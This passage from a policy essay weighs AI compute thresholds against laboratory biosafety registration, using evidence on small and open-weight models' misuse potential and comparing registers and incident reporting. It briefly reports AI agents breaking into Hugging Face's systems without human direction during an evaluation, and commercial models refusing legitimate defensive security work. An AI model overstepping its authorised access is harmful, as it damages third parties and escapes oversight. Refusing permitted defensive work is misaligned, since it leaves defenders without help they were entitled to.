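Developers can also stay below a threshold without discovering anything new. Ansari cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra compute when the model answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to Ansari. If a company downloads a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1 per cent to make it better at finding software flaws, the total is 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk, no matter how good the model has become.

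The thresholds also don't count inference compute, the compute used to run a model after training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that running models takes about four times as much compute as training them, and recommends including inference compute in any measure of performance.

Researchers disagree about whether these faults rule out compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some researchers support the thresholds if governments design them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of it. Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

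Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that they are only a first filter. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model's capability is also an imperfect proxy for risk, so switching from compute to capability tests would improve the proxy but not remove the need for one.

The premise therefore holds in both fields, though probably more strongly in AI, because a compute threshold becomes outdated continuously, while a list of microbes becomes outdated only when something new appears.

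### Fraud and disinformation with small models

SARS was off the list of regulated agents for a decade, which is good evidence that laboratories outside regulation can be about as dangerous as those within it. The evidence that AI developers below the thresholds pose comparable danger depends on the type of harm.

The case for a similar blind spot is strongest for fraud and disinformation. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It then took past cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes, and estimated the computing power needed to repeat them with models under 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost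 a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for any of them.

Puri measured the cost of generating the fake text, images and sound, but did not test whether the campaigns would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, though other studies found that people struggle to recognise fakes from small models. In any case, these harms are not comparable to the catastrophic risks that California's law and the FRONTIER Act mainly address, so leaving out fraud does not alone give those laws a blind spot.

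### Cyberattacks with open-weight models

Cyberattacks are closer to what the thresholds are for, and the best evidence on them concerns open-weight models. Two government institutes have measured how far these models are behind the leading closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared general ability. Epoch AI has one figure for cyber skills, in *Open-weight models*, and another for general ability.

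| Measure | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |

The figures depend on the tests, since AISI places a DeepSeek model five months behind and CAISI places the same model eight months behind. On AISI's tests, the gap was between six and ten months in 2025 and has since narrowed.

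A model that is a few months behind the leading models can still be dangerous, particularly if it helps with anything it is asked to do. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks based on known software flaws and security competitions. Each task had three stages: finding a flaw, demonstrating it, and turning it into a working attack. Security experts rated how much each demonstration would help an attacker, and the researchers counted the more helpful demonstrations and all working attacks as risky.

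The three open-weight models hardly ever refused, and they succeeded on 59 to 64 per cent of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. The other two succeeded on 22 and 41 per cent.

A company can filter requests to a model on its own servers. Such filters, including automatic switches to another model, accounted for 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals, so the results do not mean that open-weight models are better at hacking. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the closed models that refused everything risky, completed 78 per cent of the safe requests it accepted. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can disable refusals, monitoring and intervention in an open-weight model.

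However, an open-weight model can still be above the threshold. Neither the AISI results nor those of Saebo and colleagues show how much compute was used to train the models. On the earlier estimate, a model six months behind could fall outside California's law but still be in the EU's upper tier. DeepSeek-V3 is a documented example of a strong model below both thresholds, but it is older than the models in these tests. Some models with useful attacking skills are therefore likely to be below the American thresholds, but it is less certain that any are below the European one.

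### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker still. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but this test measured its safeguards, not whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Removing dangerous knowledge from a small model may therefore not be enough if the user can supply it.

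Raman and colleagues also warn that smaller, specialised tools may cause significant harm, especially when combined with general models. A compute threshold for general-purpose models could miss such tools. The worry about a biological blind spot is reasonable but not established, because none of this work measures how much a model below the thresholds would help someone grow or spread a pathogen.

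### Do the worst risks appear first at the frontier?

Defenders of high thresholds can argue that a dangerous ability appears first in the largest models, which the rules cover. The lags in the table support this, and so does a joint test by the British and American institutes. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models on preliminary cyber tests.

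One of the most striking incidents also came from a leading developer. Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents acting without human direction broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A developer below a compute threshold usually reaches a dangerous ability only after a larger developer has shown that it exists, which gives governments and software companies some warning. But a laboratory growing an unlisted virus is dangerous from the day it starts, even if no registered laboratory has done the same work before.

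But the warning lasts only a few months. AISI cautions that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Suppose a leading model learns in January to exploit a common type of flaw, and an open-weight model can do the same by June. A software company that fixes the flaw in March has acted in time, but a hospital that updates its systems once a year may still be exposed. Rules for the largest developers are enough only if everyone else acts quickly.

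### Who else counts the developers

No authority seems to list the AI developers below the thresholds, but outsiders can find many of them. Most developers want customers, users or recognition, so they announce their models. A BSL-3 laboratory that tests samples for one hospital has no such reason to advertise. No source on BSL-3 laboratories is as detailed as the model database Kumar and Manning used.

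Outsiders can also test a released model without having to visit its developer, as CAISI did when it compared DeepSeek's model with American ones. A laboratory's drains and air filters have to be inspected on site.

The supply of computing power is concentrated too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives this as one reason governments can use compute as a measure, along with compute being easy to quantify and detect. Ali writes in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud market, so a regulator could ask these three companies about a large share of rented chips. No similarly small group of suppliers is known to have such information about BSL-3 laboratories, though the firms that test safety cabinets might have part of it.

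These advantages are weaker for small training runs. At the average rate per chip of the largest *Thomson* run, 1,000 chips would train the same model in less than four days and reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight. Renting that many chips would be a large order for most businesses but would not stand out among a big cloud company's customers. A developer could also split the work between providers or use its own chips. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that decentralised training can spread the load over many locations.

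Some AI work is harder to count than laboratories. A company can train a model and use it only internally, so neither customers nor outside testers know about it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident belonged to a well-known company, but a similar accident at an obscure one might be the first sign that its model existed.

Another difficulty is that model weights are easy to copy. Someone who steals a microbe needs equipment and skill to grow it, while a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original and needs only suitable chips to run. A complete list of developers would therefore leave out most of the people able to misuse their models.

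Finally, an AI developer has no equivalent of a containment room. Inspectors can measure the air pressure in a BSL-3 suite and check whether its doors close. A small AI developer may have an office in one country and rent chips in another, and an inspector would learn little about the model by visiting either place. The inspector would need access to the company's records and to the model itself.

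This premise is weaker for AI developers than for laboratories, because the developers of widely used models are mostly known, even if no authority has to list them. But developers that keep their models private are as uncounted as any private laboratory.

### The EU's lower tier

The analogy fits the EU's lower tier least well, because that tier already places duties on providers far below the systemic-risk threshold. The closest American equivalent for laboratories is the NIH Guidelines, which cover many unregistered laboratories without producing a list of them.

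Lower-tier providers must publish summaries of their training data, and the exemption for open-source models does not remove this duty. Anyone could use the summaries to compile a list of these providers, just as a neighbour can find a university's experiments in its biosafety committee's minutes. If the Commission noticed an unusually capable smaller model, it could also act by designating it, whereas CDC often has no way to act on an unlisted microbe.

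The EU has closed part of the gap. It has done less to reduce the danger, since lower-tier providers do not have to assess catastrophic risks or report serious incidents unless the Commission designates their model. The tier also covers only developers that supply a model in the EU. And someone would have to choose to compile the list, roughly as researchers did when they counted BSL-4 laboratories.

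In the United States the gap is wider. A developer whose models all fall below 10^26 FLOP of training compute has no duties under California's law and would have none under the FRONTIER Act. By the definition used for laboratories, such a developer is in a blind spot if its model is as dangerous as the regulated ones.

### Does uncounted mean unmanaged?

The last premise is too strong. Many unregistered laboratories follow the federal manual and have their own biosafety committees, and Texas A&M was registered when it failed to report an infection. A small AI developer may likewise test its model carefully without being required to. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that if nobody outside a laboratory or developer knows about it, no outsider can notice that it is managing its risks badly and make it stop.

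Anderson-Samways and Acharya provide some evidence that outside control makes a difference. Between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered with the select agent program, it suspended or revoked ten registrations. From 2014 to 2021 it received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Twenty needed it, and the government refused eight.

These figures show that the program stopped some work officials considered too dangerous, but they don't show how many accidents it prevented. All three former CDC officials the researchers interviewed considered registration effective, but two were former inspectors and so were partly judging their own work. The third, who now works at a registered laboratory, said a colleague faced a year's wait for approval.

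The power to refuse or stop work achieved these results, and a list alone would not have. A list of AI developers would also need that power behind it. But while a laboratory that loses its registration must stop using its microbes, people could keep using the copies of an open-weight model they had already downloaded, even if a government ordered its developer to stop. Counting such developers is therefore most useful before they release a model.

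### Licensing or resilience

If outside control reduces risk, licensing looks like the natural answer. A government could examine developers before they trained or released a dangerous model, and withdraw the licences of those whose precautions were poor. Anderson-Samways and Acharya favour a mixture of fixed checklists and case-by-case assessment. They think Canada's pathogen rules are a better template than the American ones because Canada's cover engineered microbes as well as listed ones. They add that governments may find AI experts harder to hire than biologists.

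Others doubt that licensing suits AI. *An FDA for AI*, by Carpenter and Ezell, considers whether governments could approve advanced models as they approve medicines, and concludes that simply copying that system would suit AI risks badly. The current US administration has also ruled out licensing for now. According to the Hoover Institution, the June 2026 executive order on voluntary reviews expressly says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

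The most developed case against licensing comes from Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology*, their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open-weight models. They say the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule, so enforcement would have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper.

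They also think restricting who may build advanced models can increase risk. If only a few companies may do so, many products will depend on the same models, and a single flaw could affect them all. Outside researchers would have less access to the models to study their dangers. A country that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if someone leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one.

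The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* proposes resilience as the alternative, meaning the ability to limit harm whoever causes it. It points out that the world dealt with internet worms by fixing software and paying people to report flaws, not by restricting access to computers. For AI, it recommends that governments help hospitals, schools and power companies find weaknesses in their own systems. For biological threats, it recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

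The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument. When the company tried to investigate the attack, leading commercial models refused to help with important defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models running on its own machines. Rules that made open-weight models hard to obtain would have left it with fewer options.

But governments have been slow to pay for resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They agree that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. That concession matters because a delay of a few months most helps the hospitals and small agencies that take longest to repair their systems.

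Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI can lower only some of the barriers to a biological attack, because an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. If so, controlling the places where people can grow dangerous microbes is one of the main remaining safeguards, and the US government does not know where all of those places are. Their reasoning implies, though they do not say so, that uncounted laboratories may be a more urgent problem than uncounted AI developers, at least for biological risks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes a similarly broad view, dividing responsibility among AI developers, cloud companies, DNA suppliers, laboratories and others.

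Narayanan and Kapoor object to making developers ask permission, but they support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and a duty to report harmful events, because these would help whether AI turned out to be an ordinary technology or a much more dangerous one. This leaves room for agreement on measures that count developers without licensing them.

### A cheap register

McKernon and colleagues propose a register with no licensing and no compulsory safety standards. Before deploying a model, developers would register details including its size, training compute, data, test results and security measures, and they would check the entry twice a year. The government could fine developers that failed to register, and businesses would have to check that any advanced model they used was registered.

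Their register would still miss developers below current thresholds, because they set the entry level above the models that existed in 2024. It would count the next generation of leading models but leave out smaller ones. A government could count these developers by using the same design with a much lower entry level, such as 10^24 FLOP. An estimated 50 to 100 models were above that level in mid-2025, so the list would have been manageable at first but would grow quickly.

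Registration could take developers little time. In an invented example, 150 developers who each spent five working days on every half-yearly update would spend 1,500 days a year, or the time of about seven full-time employees. A simpler form with only a name, an address and the compute used would take even less time. McKernon and colleagues note that the EU's chemicals register starts at one tonne a year, so a low size threshold for registration alone has a precedent.

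British laboratory notifications suggest that a register would give officials a usable list of organisations but not an exact count of what they do. The Reedley case suggests that a register would miss people who hide. To add much to what public databases already show, it would also have to cover models that developers use only internally, which means requiring registration soon after training, not just before deployment.

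### Reports from cloud companies

Cloud companies could tell the government which customers use more than a set amount of compute. The government could then count developers who do not come forward, including those with unreleased models. The cost to the few large providers would be moderate, since they already measure usage for billing. The loss of privacy could be a bigger drawback, because the reports would reveal customers' business plans.

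The reporting level could not be set low enough to catch the fraud and disinformation campaigns without producing a flood of reports about harmless work. Puri compared the campaigns with ordinary uses of AI, including spam detection, transcribing customer calls and predicting the structure of proteins. Every ordinary use needed more computing power than any of the campaigns.

Reports on rented chips would share the weakness of the early select agent rules, which covered shipments but not possession. They would miss a company that owned its chips and anyone who downloaded a finished model and ran it on a few machines. They would be most useful as a check on a register, just as cabinet-testing firms could help find laboratories missing from one.

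### Incident reports

A duty to report serious incidents could apply to developers of any size. A developer would have to act only when something went wrong, so in most years the duty would add no expense. Bommasani and colleagues support incident reporting for AI because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and because existing regulators could deal with some of the problems the reports revealed.

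The select agent program receives most of its release reports from unregistered organisations, which shows that a reporting duty can work for organisations outside a register. But those reports reveal little without a count of the organisations that might have reported. Similarly, if ten small AI developers reported a serious incident in a year, officials would not know whether they were ten out of 50 or 5,000.

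Developers may also fail to report incidents, as Texas A&M did, or may never hear about them. Developers of open-weight models are less likely to hear, because they cannot see what people do with the copies they download. Users and victims would need to be able to report incidents as well.

### Regular revision of thresholds

Revising the thresholds would not by itself produce a count of developers, but it could bring overlooked ones under existing rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the thresholds, and notes that the European Commission can update its threshold without full approval from Parliament. Bommasani and colleagues go further and recommend that policymakers also be able to change what the thresholds measure.

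A panel would be inexpensive, but each time it lowered the threshold, more developers would take on the full set of duties at once. A government with a register could see in advance how many developers a lower threshold would add.

The select agent program shows the risk of relying on review alone. The SARS virus stayed off the list for about a decade, even though reviews were required every two years. An AI threshold that took as long to change would be out of date several times over, and developers could meanwhile release many open-weight models that regulators could not later recall.
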